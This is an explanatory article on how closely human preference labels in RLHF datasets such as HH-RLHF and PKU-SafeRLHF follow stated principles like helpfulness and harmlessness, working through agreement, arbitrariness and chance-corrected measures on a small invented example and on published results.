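# How far human preference labels reflect stated criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness

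## What is a preference label, and which criteria is it meant to reflect?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called the annotator, chose. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect hundreds of thousands of these labels to train models toward the kind of response people choose and to rank finished models against one another. Researchers often present the labels as measurements of helpfulness or harmlessness. Each of these is a principle, meaning a stated criterion for judging one response better than another. But a label doesn't include the annotator's reason for the choice, so researchers need to check whether a given principle guided it.

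### From one choice to a trained model

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave its crowdworkers (people hired online for small paid tasks) written instructions with worked examples. Some of these appear in the appendix to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In one example, a cat owner has just got a dog and asks how to introduce the two. One possible response claims that 70% of homes with several pets have trouble between the animals, and that feeding them side by side at every meal always works. Another recommends a slow, controlled introduction, a safe space for each animal, and professional help if serious problems arise. According to the instructions, the feeding advice is wrong and the statistic is invented, while the second response is correct and suitably humble.

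A preference label has three parts: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It doesn't record the annotator's reason, so someone who picks the slow introduction for its friendlier tone, without noticing the invented statistic, creates the same label as someone who noticed it. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the comparisons marked weakest. They treated all the others as equal, with no ties, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

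The labels then train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. In the notation of Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, slightly shortened, it reads:

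P(y1 preferred to y0) = σ(r(y1) − r(y0))

Here r(y) is the score of response y to the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all labels. If the model scores the feeding advice one point above the slow introduction, the loss on this label is 1.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.31, so training raises the score of the slow introduction relative to the feeding advice.

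In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because too much optimization for the score produces responses that score well only because of the reward model's errors. Their final training stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model applied whatever criterion the original labels reflected to responses that no annotator had seen.

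The formula gives each response a single latent quality score, r, which depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the annotator or the principle. The scores also put responses in a single order, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. When two annotators disagree, the formula treats their choices as noisy readings of the same quantity. If 75% of labels favor one response in a pair, every annotator might be unsure and choose it three times in four, or three quarters of them might always put accuracy first while the rest always put warmth first. With one label per person, both groups produce the same data, and the reward model learns the same 1.1-point gap between the responses.

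Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the matching assumptions about people: the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many answers recovers the true signal. They accept this as a fair approximation when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response meet these conditions. Bai and colleagues tested more narrowly whether the predicted probabilities match how often crowdworkers choose a response. The match was very good for a reward model trained on helpfulness labels alone, while predictions from one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident. These results are decent evidence that the formula describes which response people pick, but they don't show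 why people pick it.

### What the instructions asked for

An annotator's own idea of "better" can affect the label more when the instructions specify less, and four widely used collections differ a lot in how much their instructions specify.

Anthropic's 2022 dataset HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") comes from crowdworkers' conversations with the company's own models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. In one task, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, so training for harmlessness requires treating the unchosen response as the better one. Bai and colleagues write that they did not aim to define "helpful" or "harmless" and largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions.

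Workers did receive some guidance, and it blurred the distinction between helpfulness and harmlessness. The longer instructions for the helpfulness task told them to fact-check plausible claims, distrust web links and never reward invented information. The instructions also said the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, which is a matter of harmlessness. A later message to a selected group of workers suggested counting factual inaccuracy as a harm, so accuracy could affect both kinds of label. Still, the two sets of labels conflict strongly, and reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

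For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset from Peking University, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had 28 full-time crowdworkers compare responses from small Alpaca models, which are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama, and label helpfulness and safety separately. The helpfulness guidelines rank accuracy first, then the amount of relevant information and its concision, then adherence to the instructions in the prompt. Under the safety guidelines, safety is independent of all of these. Separate labels are useful because the two criteria can favor different responses. In one published pair, a user asks how to hack into a government database, and both responses recommend targeted phishing emails. The annotators marked the first response as more helpful and the second as safer.

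Another pair is harder to read. A user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence; one response explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Both labels favor the warning. Perhaps the annotator judged the legal advice more accurate, or perhaps disapproval of the bribe leaked into the helpfulness label. The data cannot settle it, even with written guidelines and two separate questions. (Ji and colleagues also collected a third kind of label, in which the annotator weighs helpfulness against harmlessness in a single choice.)

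For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting potentially harmful text. They trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Each labeler ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise labels per prompt. When criteria clashed, the instructions put helpfulness to the user first for training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. A labeler could therefore correctly give the same pair opposite labels in the two phases.

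Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, gives voters no criterion for judging answers. It is a public website where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and clicks on the better one, on "tie" or on "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose this design because it is difficult to set a consistent grading rubric for so many users. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the result, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above three million. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which here gives a score to each model instead of each response. Chiang and colleagues describe their study as an assessment of helpfulness that overlooks safety,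 but voters only had to say which answer was better.

### How often people agree

All four projects report how often people gave the same label to the same pair. Random clicking would produce 50% agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a useful comparison, an earlier project in which labelers had the much narrower task of comparing summaries.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
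|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | labelers with researchers (training data) | 73% |
| | labelers with each other (training data) | 72% |
| Bai and colleagues, HH-RLHF | crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | screened labelers with each other | 72.6% |
| | separate, unscreened labelers with each other | 77.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | crowdworkers with researchers | 83.8% |
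| | crowdworkers with the quality-control team | 85.1% |
| Chiang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | users with experts | 72.8% to 83.1% |
| | experts with each other | 79.4% and 89.8% |

The figures in the column can't be used to rank label quality, because the prompts, the models and the difficulty of the pairs all differ. Difficulty alone can change the figures a lot. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons.

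Anthropic's 63% agreement figure comes from about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor, but they also suspect the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. They had selected workers by the quality of their writing rather than by agreement, partly because workers who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores.

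The high agreement figures for PKU-SafeRLHF are weaker evidence than they appear that its labels follow the guidelines. Annotators saw labels and analyses suggested by GPT-4 before choosing their own. GPT-4 and then people inspected the labels, and the project sent back batches for relabeling if too few passed. Both steps can raise agreement whether or not they bring the labels closer to the guidelines. The published table also does not separate helpfulness from safety.

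Even careful labelers disagree on some pairs. The Arena experts were Berkeley graduate students who compared responses from GPT-4-Turbo with responses from either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine, but still disagreed on 10% to 20% of pairs. Chiang and colleagues attribute this mostly to prompts that have no correct answer. They attribute the additional disagreement between ordinary users and experts mainly to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

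### Agreement with each other, and agreement with a principle

Three questions about agreement are easily confused: whether annotators agree with each other, whether a label agrees with a stated principle, and whether the principle is a good one. Only the first can be answered from the table. Agreement with researchers is slightly better evidence on the second, since the researchers wrote the instructions, but their labels also record only a choice, without a reason.

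Annotators can agree with each other and still depart from the principle they are meant to apply. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and its longer instructions warned that the assistant often makes up websites. Yet Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that did not work. If one response links to a nonexistent pet site and the other admits that it cannot look anything up, two annotators who both choose the link agree completely, but both labels go against the honesty principle. Adding annotators does not fix this if most of them share the same preference. In the summarization project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% because it corrected individual mistakes, not shared ones.

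Annotators can also follow the instructions and still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each of them can apply their own reading consistently. Even when the wording is clear, several principles may apply to the same pair of replies. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. An assistant should be accurate about the possible causes, refer the user to a doctor and avoid frightening them, and which reply looks best depends on how the annotator ranks those three aims.

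The third question is about what models ought to do, which labels cannot show. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines include two responses to a user who wants to steal corporate secrets. Both give equivalent working advice, and the guidelines rate the shorter one as more helpful because it is more concise. An annotator who follows that rule produces a label that fully agrees with the stated principle, but the label does not show whether a model should learn to write more concise instructions for theft. Ji and colleagues address that question with a second label for safety, while a dataset with a single label per pair leaves it to the annotator.

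## How is agreement between a principle and human labels measured?

Researchers can measure agreement without knowing the annotators' reasons. They choose a set of principles, determine which response in each pair each principle favors, and count how often annotators chose the same one. The published measures count different subsets of the pairs, so the same labels can show 80% agreement with a set of principles on one measure and 40% on another.

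### From a principle to a vote

Researchers rarely test the principles given in the annotators' instructions. Buyl and colleagues tested 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. One statement was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". For *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gathered 495 statements from AI research, public input and psychology, kept 185, and rewrote each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". For *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) showed labeled pairs to a language model and had it propose principles that might explain the choices.

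A score's meaning depends on where the principle came from. If annotators never saw the principle, a low score doesn't show that they ignored their instructions. If a model proposed the principle after reading the labels, it will probably fit those labels better than new ones. For this reason, Clifford and colleagues report scores on pairs the model did not see when it proposed the principles.

The next step is to find the principle vote, which is the response in a pair that better fits a single principle, or "neither" if the principle does not distinguish them. For a principle such as "maximize output length", a program can count characters. Most principles require some judgment, so researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that compares the two responses under one principle at a time. Buyl and colleagues, who call this model the oracle, used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They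 gave it the user's prompt, one principle and both responses, but not the human label, and asked for A, B, or "NA" if neither response clearly followed the principle more closely or if the principle was irrelevant. They asked about each pair in both orders and discarded the few cases where the answer changed with the order. All the measures below treat these votes as correct, although judge models make errors.

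For example, in one pair from HH-RLHF, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The first reply asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. The second asks whether it would help to know how belief in God can be good for the friend. GPT-4o voted for the first reply under "be helpful" and "be obedient", for the second under "balance both sides" and "avoid harm", and for neither under the other 17 principles. The annotator chose the second reply.

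Buyl and colleagues compare a principle with the human label by coding both as numbers. In slightly shortened notation, the human label h is +1 if the annotator chose the first response and −1 if the annotator chose the second. The value v(c) is coded the same way for the response that principle c favors, with 0 for "neither". The product h × v(c) is then +1 if the principle and the label agree, −1 if they disagree, and 0 if the principle favors neither response.

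### Ten pairs and two principles

The table shows how each vote compares with the human label in an invented example with ten labeled pairs and two principles, Helpful and Safe. The example is small enough that readers can check every measure by hand.

| Pair | Vote of Helpful | Vote of Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | matches the human | matches the human |
| 3 | matches the human | neither |
| 4 | neither | matches the human |
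| 5 | opposes the human | opposes the human |
| 6 and 7 | opposes the human | matches the human |
| 8 | matches the human | opposes the human |
| 9 and 10 | neither | neither |

### Coverage and agreement rate

Clifford and colleagues define two numbers for a single principle. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the principle favors one of the responses. The agreement rate, which they call accuracy, is the share of those pairs on which the principle and the human label favor the same response.

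coverage(c) = (pairs with v(c) ≠ 0) / (all pairs)

agreement rate(c) = (pairs with v(c) = h) / (pairs with v(c) ≠ 0)

Helpful has a vote on every pair except 4, 9 and 10, so its coverage is 7/10. Its vote matches the human label on pairs 1, 2, 3 and 8, an agreement rate of 4/7, or 57%. Safe also covers 7 of the 10 pairs, but its vote matches the human label on pairs 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, an agreement rate of 5/7, or 71%.

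Either number can mislead on its own. A principle that covers 2 pairs in 1,000 and matches the human on both has a perfect agreement rate but explains almost nothing about the dataset. In their improved method for generating principles, Clifford and colleagues therefore discard candidates that cover fewer than 2% to 4% of pairs or match the human on fewer than 55% to 60% of the pairs they cover. They still consider the two numbers incomplete, partly because a principle can score well on both and be redundant. For example, "be polite" and "be courteous" would get identical scores if they always produced the same votes.

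A high agreement rate also doesn't show that annotators used the principle. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which measures which personality traits human labels favor, warns that its scores show correlation and can't establish what annotators intended. If the more helpful response is usually the longer one, an annotator who always picks the longer response will produce a high agreement rate for Helpful without judging helpfulness.

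Some studies don't allow "neither" at all. Kyrychenko and colleagues had their judge model, Llama-3-8B, pick a response under every principle, so every principle covers every pair. This makes the scores easy to compare, but it mixes relevance with agreement. If the judge model in effect guesses when a principle is irrelevant, the result is:

forced-choice agreement = coverage × agreement rate + (1 − coverage) × 50%

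In the ten pairs, Helpful would fall from 57% to 55% and Safe from 71% to 65%. The effect is much larger for narrow principles. A principle that applies to 5% of pairs and matches the human label on all of them would score only 52.5%. Kyrychenko and colleagues report 51.3% for a principle against giving financial advice, which could mean either that people disregarded the principle or that the conversations rarely touched on money. If the judge model falls back on general quality instead of guessing when a principle is irrelevant, the score rises for reasons unrelated to the principle.

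### Consensus, conflict and indifference

An annotator who goes against Safe may have done so for the sake of Helpful, and the agreement rate of Safe can't reveal this. Buyl and colleagues therefore look at all the votes on a pair together, and every pair falls into exactly one of three cases:

- Consensus: at least one principle has a vote, and no two votes oppose each other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favor different responses, so v(c) × v(c′) = −1 for some principles c and c′.
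- Indifference: no principle favors either response, so v(c) = 0 for every c.

This sorting does not use the human label. In the example, pairs 1 to 5 show consensus, pairs 6 to 8 show conflict, and pairs 9 and 10 show indifference.

The three cases come from a comparison with judges in court, who have discretion where the law conflicts or doesn't settle a case. By analogy, an annotator has to use judgment when principles conflict and is unconstrained when all are indifferent. On a consensus pair the principles already determine the better response, and Buyl and colleagues call a choice against them arbitrary. Discretion arbitrariness is the share of such choices:

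discretion arbitrariness = (consensus pairs in which the annotator chose the response the principles reject) / (all consensus pairs)

Only pair 5 counts against the annotator here, so arbitrariness is 1/5, or 20%.

"Arbitrary" is a strong word for this, because the annotator in pair 5 may have noticed a false claim in the response that both principles favored. That would be a good reason that the listed principles don't cover. A consensus can also be weak, since with 21 principles, one vote and 20 abstentions count as a consensus just as much as 21 matching votes do.

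The arbitrariness figure also depends on which principles are on the list. If researchers tested Safe alone, all seven pairs it covers would count as consensus. The annotator went against Safe in two of them (pairs 5 and 8), so arbitrariness would be 29%. Adding Helpful lowers the figure to 20% with the same labels, mainly because pair 8 becomes a conflict and drops out of the count. Buyl and colleagues expect longer lists to reduce indifference and produce more consensus, but probably more conflict too. Arbitrariness figures from studies with different lists are therefore not directly comparable.

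### Which principle wins a conflict

For conflicts, Buyl and colleagues measure how often an annotator sides with one principle over another, which they call principle supremacy:

supremacy of c over c′ = (pairs with v(c) = h and v(c′) = −h) / (pairs with v(c) × v(c′) = −1)

Safe wins pairs 6 and 7, and Helpful wins pair 8, so the supremacy of Safe over Helpful is 2/3 and that of Helpful over Safe is 1/3. The two always add up to 1.

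With more principles, a single label can produce several wins. In the atheism example, "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" each get a win over both "be helpful" and "be obedient", for a total of four wins from one choice. The annotator may have cared about only one of these principles, or none.

A list of 21 principles contains 210 possible match-ups, so Buyl and colleagues summarize them with one priority weight, w(c), per principle. The idea comes from Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The link is the same logistic function σ that turns reward scores into probabilities:

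predicted supremacy of c over c′ = σ(w(c) − w(c′))

The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the observed wins as probable as possible. Writing S for the observed supremacy of c over c′, and f for the share of all pairs on which those two principles conflict, it maximizes this sum over all match-ups:

Σ f × [S × ln σ(w(c) − w(c′)) + (1 − S) × ln σ(w(c′) − w(c))]

The factor f gives frequent conflicts more influence than rare ones. With only two principles, the weights can fit the data exactly. The condition σ(w(Safe) − w(Helpful)) = 2/3 gives w(Safe) − w(Helpful) = ln((2/3)/(1/3)) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The fit depends only on differences between weights, so adding 5 to both weights doesn't change it.

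With three principles, the weights also imply results for conflicts that were not used to compute them. Suppose Safe wins two thirds of its conflicts with Helpful, and Helpful wins two thirds of its conflicts with a third principle, Concise. The gap between the weights of Safe and Concise is then 2 × ln 2, which implies that Safe wins 80% of their conflicts. If annotators side with Concise in most of those conflicts, no set of weights can reproduce all three results, and the published ranking does not show the contradiction.

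Estimates based on few conflicts can also be extreme. If Safe had won all three conflicts in the example, its supremacy would be 1 and the best-fitting difference would be infinite. Buyl and colleagues exclude principles that always win or always lose from the fit and place them at the top or bottom of the ranking. That may be reasonable in a large dataset, but three pairs are poor evidence that an annotator would never put helpfulness first.

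The last measure, discretion discrepancy, compares how two annotators rank the same principles. One annotator is often a model, so the measure can be used to check whether the model has learned the priorities in the human labels.

discretion discrepancy = (pairs of principles that the two annotators rank in opposite order) / (all pairs of principles)

Buyl and colleagues measure the discrepancy between two rankings of principles with the normalized Kendall tau distance, adjusted for ties. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones, and it averages 0.5 for unrelated rankings. If a person ranks Safe, Helpful, Concise and a model ranks Safe, Concise, Helpful, they disagree on one of three pairs, so the discrepancy is 0.33.

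The discrepancy depends only on the order of the principles, so a small change in the labels can have a large effect when the list is short. If a second annotator gives the same labels as the first on nine of the ten pairs but sides with Helpful on pair 7, and the judge model's votes stay the same, the supremacy of Safe over Helpful drops from 2/3 to 1/3 and the ranking flips. The discrepancy is then 1, the maximum, even though the two annotators agree 90% of the time. The effect is smaller in a long list, where one reversal among 210 changes the discrepancy by less than half a percentage point. Two annotators can also have a discrepancy of 0 when one barely prefers Safe and the other almost always prefers it.

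### Why the same labels give such different figures

The results for the ten pairs differ mostly because their denominators differ. The last column of the table shows what each measure would average if annotators chose by flipping a fair coin.

| Measure | Pairs counted | Result | Coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of Helpful, and of Safe | all 10 | 70% each | 70% each |
| Agreement rate of Helpful | 7 covered pairs | 57% | 50% |
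| Agreement rate of Safe | 7 covered pairs | 71% | 50% |
| Discretion arbitrariness | 5 consensus pairs | 20% | 50% |
| Supremacy of Safe over Helpful | 3 conflicts | 67% | 50% |
| Labels that follow an undisputed principle | all 10 | 40% | 25% |

A researcher could truthfully report that annotators followed the principles in 80% of the clear cases, or that only 40% of the labels follow an undisputed principle. Both figures count the same four labels, on pairs 1 to 4, but the first divides them by the five consensus pairs and the second by all ten pairs.

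Of the six labels outside the 40% figure, only the one on pair 5 goes against both principles. In the three conflicts, the annotator had to go against one principle whatever they chose. They may have weighed the two carefully, so the 40% figure doesn't show that they ignored the principles in the other cases. For pairs 9 and 10, the annotator may have used a criterion that isn't on the list, or none. The 80% figure leaves out the five conflict and indifference pairs, so it would stay the same if the dataset contained a thousand more pairs on which neither principle favors a response.

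Counting every pair where at least one principle matches the human gives an even higher figure, 7 of the 10 pairs, or 70%. This overstates how well the principles account for the labels, because three of those seven pairs are conflicts, where some principle matches the human whichever response the human picks. With a long enough list of varied principles, the figure approaches 100% for any labels, including random ones.

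For each principle, Buyl and colleagues also plot the share of all pairs on which it agrees with the human, disagrees, or is indifferent. In the example, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30% for Helpful, and 50%, 20% and 30% for Safe. These shares are more informative than an agreement rate alone because they determine both coverage and agreement rate. They don't show how many pairs are conflicts, since that depends on whether the votes of different principles fall on the same pairs.

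Labels assigned by coin flip have an expected agreement rate of 50% with any principle, however good the principle or accurate the votes, because the coin lands on the response the principle favors half the time. The same reasoning applies to arbitrariness and supremacy. Coverage stays the same because it doesn't use the labels. The share of labels that follow an undisputed principle falls to half of the five consensus pairs, or 25% of all pairs. An agreement rate of 71% is therefore less than halfway between chance and a perfect match. A rate well below 50% would mean that annotators tend to choose against the principle.

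In small samples, chance can also produce rates far from 50%. Coin flips would match Safe on at least 5 of 7 pairs about 23% of the time, so the ten pairs provide almost no evidence that the annotator cared about safety. Coin flips would match at least 50 of 70 pairs, which is the same rate, less than once in 1,000 tries. Findeis and colleagues test each trait's agreement against 50% in this way and require stronger evidence when they test many traits at once. Their standard list has 40 traits, so at the usual 5% threshold about two would pass by chance if the labels were random.

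### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, rescales agreement so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A negative κ means less agreement than chance would give. If the order of the two responses is random, p_e is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to κ = 2 × p_o − 1. Kappa is then 0.14 for Helpful and 0.43 for Safe.

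Kappa excludes pairs that a principle doesn't cover, so Findeis and colleagues multiply it by coverage, which they call relevance, and name the product strength. The result is 0.1 for Helpful and 0.3 for Safe. When p_e is 0.5, strength is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by all pairs, which for Helpful is (4 − 3)/10. Strength is convenient for ranking principles, but it doesn't show whether a score comes from wide coverage or high agreement. For example, a principle that covers every pair with 55% agreement and one that covers a tenth of the pairs with perfect agreement both have a strength of 0.1.

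Researchers who don't set p_e in advance usually estimate it from how often each side gives each answer. For two answers, A and B, p_e is the probability that both sides would say A plus the probability that both would say B, if each answered at random with its own observed frequencies. With preference data, this estimate can make kappa very misleading. If a file always lists the chosen response first, the human answer is always A. Then p_e and p_o both equal the share of principle votes for A, so kappa is 0 even if the principle matches the human on 90% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues avoid this by fixing p_e at 0.5, which is justified because their judge model receives the responses in shuffled order.

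A similar problem arises whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two judge models label 100 pairs for whether a rarely relevant principle applies. Each marks five pairs as "yes", including two that both mark. They agree on 94 pairs, but chance alone would give 90.5% agreement (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95), so kappa is only 0.37. If each had marked half the pairs as "yes", the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares commercial recommendations from different AI providers, contains a real case with 95.1% agreement, a chance baseline of 93.0% and a kappa of 0.29.

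Researchers disagree about what to do with such results. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that kappa can lead to biased conclusions once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, and recommends AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to imbalance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports the objection that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so it measures something else rather than fixing kappa. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* defends the low kappa as less misleading than the raw percentage. That seems right for the two judge models above, because in 92 of their 94 agreements both answered that the principle was irrelevant. At least one answered yes for eight pairs, but both did for only two. Still, a kappa of 0.37 means something very different here than it would with evenly split data, so it is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the frequency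 of each answer.

When the only question is which response is better, shuffling the order of the responses largely removes the imbalance between answers. The imbalance returns when "neither" counts as an answer, because many principles are irrelevant to most pairs. Buyl and colleagues mention that kappa works poorly on unbalanced data when they explain why they compare annotators by their rankings of principles instead.

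## How often do human labels agree with the stated principles?

Buyl and colleagues applied their measures to two open safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. On pairs where every principle that favored a response favored the same one, HH-RLHF's annotators chose the other response 28.9% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF the figure was between 14% and 20%, depending on which question the annotators had answered. These percentages exclude the pairs on which the principles either conflicted or favored neither response, which made up about half of HH-RLHF and about 60% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

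### The pairs and the principles

Buyl and colleagues used the 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They left out the helpfulness part because its examples depended more on style and correctness than on a balance between broad principles. All the results below therefore rest on labels from workers who were asked which response was more harmful, not which was more useful.

The 16,422 test pairs taken from PKU-SafeRLHF combine two versions of the data, one with a single general label that weighs helpfulness and safety together, and one with a separate label for each. The published standard errors are about the size expected if each kind of label covered half of the pairs, so each PKU-SafeRLHF figure is probably based on about 8,200 pairs.

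Neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used the 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, which the datasets' annotators had never seen. Most concern harm, rights, equality or politics, and only two or three concern how well a response does what the user asked.

The short names of the principles can be misleading. For example, "Be confident in responses" stands for a statement that the AI should never give information unless it is very confident that the information is valid, which is closer to caution than to confidence. Some statements also contradict each other by design, such as one that puts the common good above individual preferences and rights and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare. If both apply to the same pair of responses, they will very likely favor different ones, and any label the annotator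 gives will then disagree with one of them.

The analysis treats all the labels in a dataset as the work of one annotator. A ranking of principles for "the human annotator" of HH-RLHF therefore describes a pool of crowdworkers and may not match any single worker's priorities.

### How many labels follow an undisputed principle

The table shows the share of each of the three cases and the discretion arbitrariness. Standard errors are in parentheses. The last column is calculated from the consensus share and the arbitrariness.

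| Labels | Consensus | Conflict | Indifference | Arbitrariness | Labels that follow an undisputed principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 50.7% | 16.3% | 33.0% | 28.9% (±1.3) | 36.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, general | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% | 14.4% (±0.6) | 33.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% | 20.0% (±0.7) | 31.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% | 14.0% (±0.6) | 33.6% |

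Buyl and colleagues write that conflicts make up 15% to 20% of pairs, but the shares they plot are a little lower, at 16.3% and 13.5%. Conflicts are the rarest of the three cases in both datasets. The researchers conclude that annotators have too much discretion, but most of that discretion comes from indifference, which accounts for two thirds of the pairs without a consensus in HH-RLHF and more than three quarters in PKU-SafeRLHF. Indifference may only mean that the list of principles is missing the relevant criterion.

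The arbitrariness rate for HH-RLHF is twice that for the general labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Yet a slightly larger share of HH-RLHF labels follow an undisputed principle (last column), because the dataset has more consensus pairs. Chance explains part of this, since random labeling would produce shares of 25.4% for HH-RLHF and 19.6% for PKU-SafeRLHF. The general labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are about 14 points above that baseline, and the HH-RLHF labels are about 11 points above theirs.

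The labels are clearly not random with respect to the principles. HH-RLHF's labels go against the consensus on about 345 of roughly 1,190 consensus pairs (28.9%). Coin flips would do so on nearly 600, a difference of about 16 standard errors. The crowdworkers had not read the principles, yet they agreed with the consensus 71.1% of the time, more often than they agreed with Anthropic's own researchers (about 63%) in the small check by Bai and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the 63% comes from a different sample that included helpfulness comparisons, and consensus pairs may be easier than average. Still, it suggests that some of the 28.9% is the ordinary disagreement that would appear between any two careful people.

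PKU-SafeRLHF's lower rates of disagreement may be partly due to GPT-4's influence on its labels. Its annotators saw labels suggested by GPT-4 before choosing their own, and GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, supplied the principle votes. If the two models tend to favor the same responses, labels influenced by GPT-4 will match GPT-4o's votes more often, even if they don't follow the principles better.

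### What a rate of 28.9% can mean

As a simple model, suppose annotators follow the principles on some consensus pairs and choose at random on the rest. Random choices go against the consensus half the time, so the share of random labels is twice the arbitrariness. Under this model, HH-RLHF's arbitrariness of 28.9% would mean that about 58% of its labels on consensus pairs were random and the other 42% followed the principles. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the random share would be 29% for the general label, 40% for helpfulness and 28% for safety.

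The 28.9% disagreement rate doesn't show that annotators were guessing. An annotator who always applied one criterion of their own would produce the same rate if that criterion matched the consensus on 71.1% of pairs. For example, some annotators may have chosen whichever response refused more firmly. Errors in GPT-4o's votes would also raise the rate, even if every annotator applied the principles correctly.

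A second label for each pair would help distinguish these explanations. Under the coin-flip model, if all workers guess on the same 57.8% of consensus pairs, two workers would agree on 71.1% of all consensus pairs (the clear pairs plus half of the others). If each worker guesses on a different random selection, agreement drops to 58.9%, since both workers follow the principles on only 17.8% of pairs (0.422 × 0.422) and agree by chance on half of the rest. If all workers instead consistently apply the same unlisted criterion, they would agree on nearly every pair while still going against the principles on 28.9% of them. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so the published data cannot show which explanation is right.

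PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators labeled the same responses separately for helpfulness and safety, provides some evidence that labels depart systematically from the principles. The principle votes don't depend on the labels, so both kinds of label are compared with the same consensus. The helpfulness labels go against that consensus on 20.0% of pairs and the safety labels on 14.0%, a gap of more than six standard errors. The gap has to come from the question the annotators answered. The safety labels fit better, as expected with a list of principles made up mostly of statements about harm and rights.

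The same reasoning applies to HH-RLHF in the other direction. For a harmless request, "be helpful" might favor the more detailed of two replies while the other 20 principles abstain, which makes a weak consensus. A worker asked which reply is more harmful might pick the detailed one, because it says more and has more room for a mistake. The dataset then records the shorter reply as the better one, and the measure counts the worker's choice as arbitrary, even though the worker answered the question Anthropic asked. The published figures don't show how many of the 345 departures are like this. One could drop the principles about helpfulness and obedience and recompute the rate, but that would also change which pairs count as a consensus.

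Consensuses that rest on only a few votes are probably common, because in both datasets each of the 21 principles, including "be helpful", favors neither response on more than half of the pairs.

### Is "arbitrary" a fair word?

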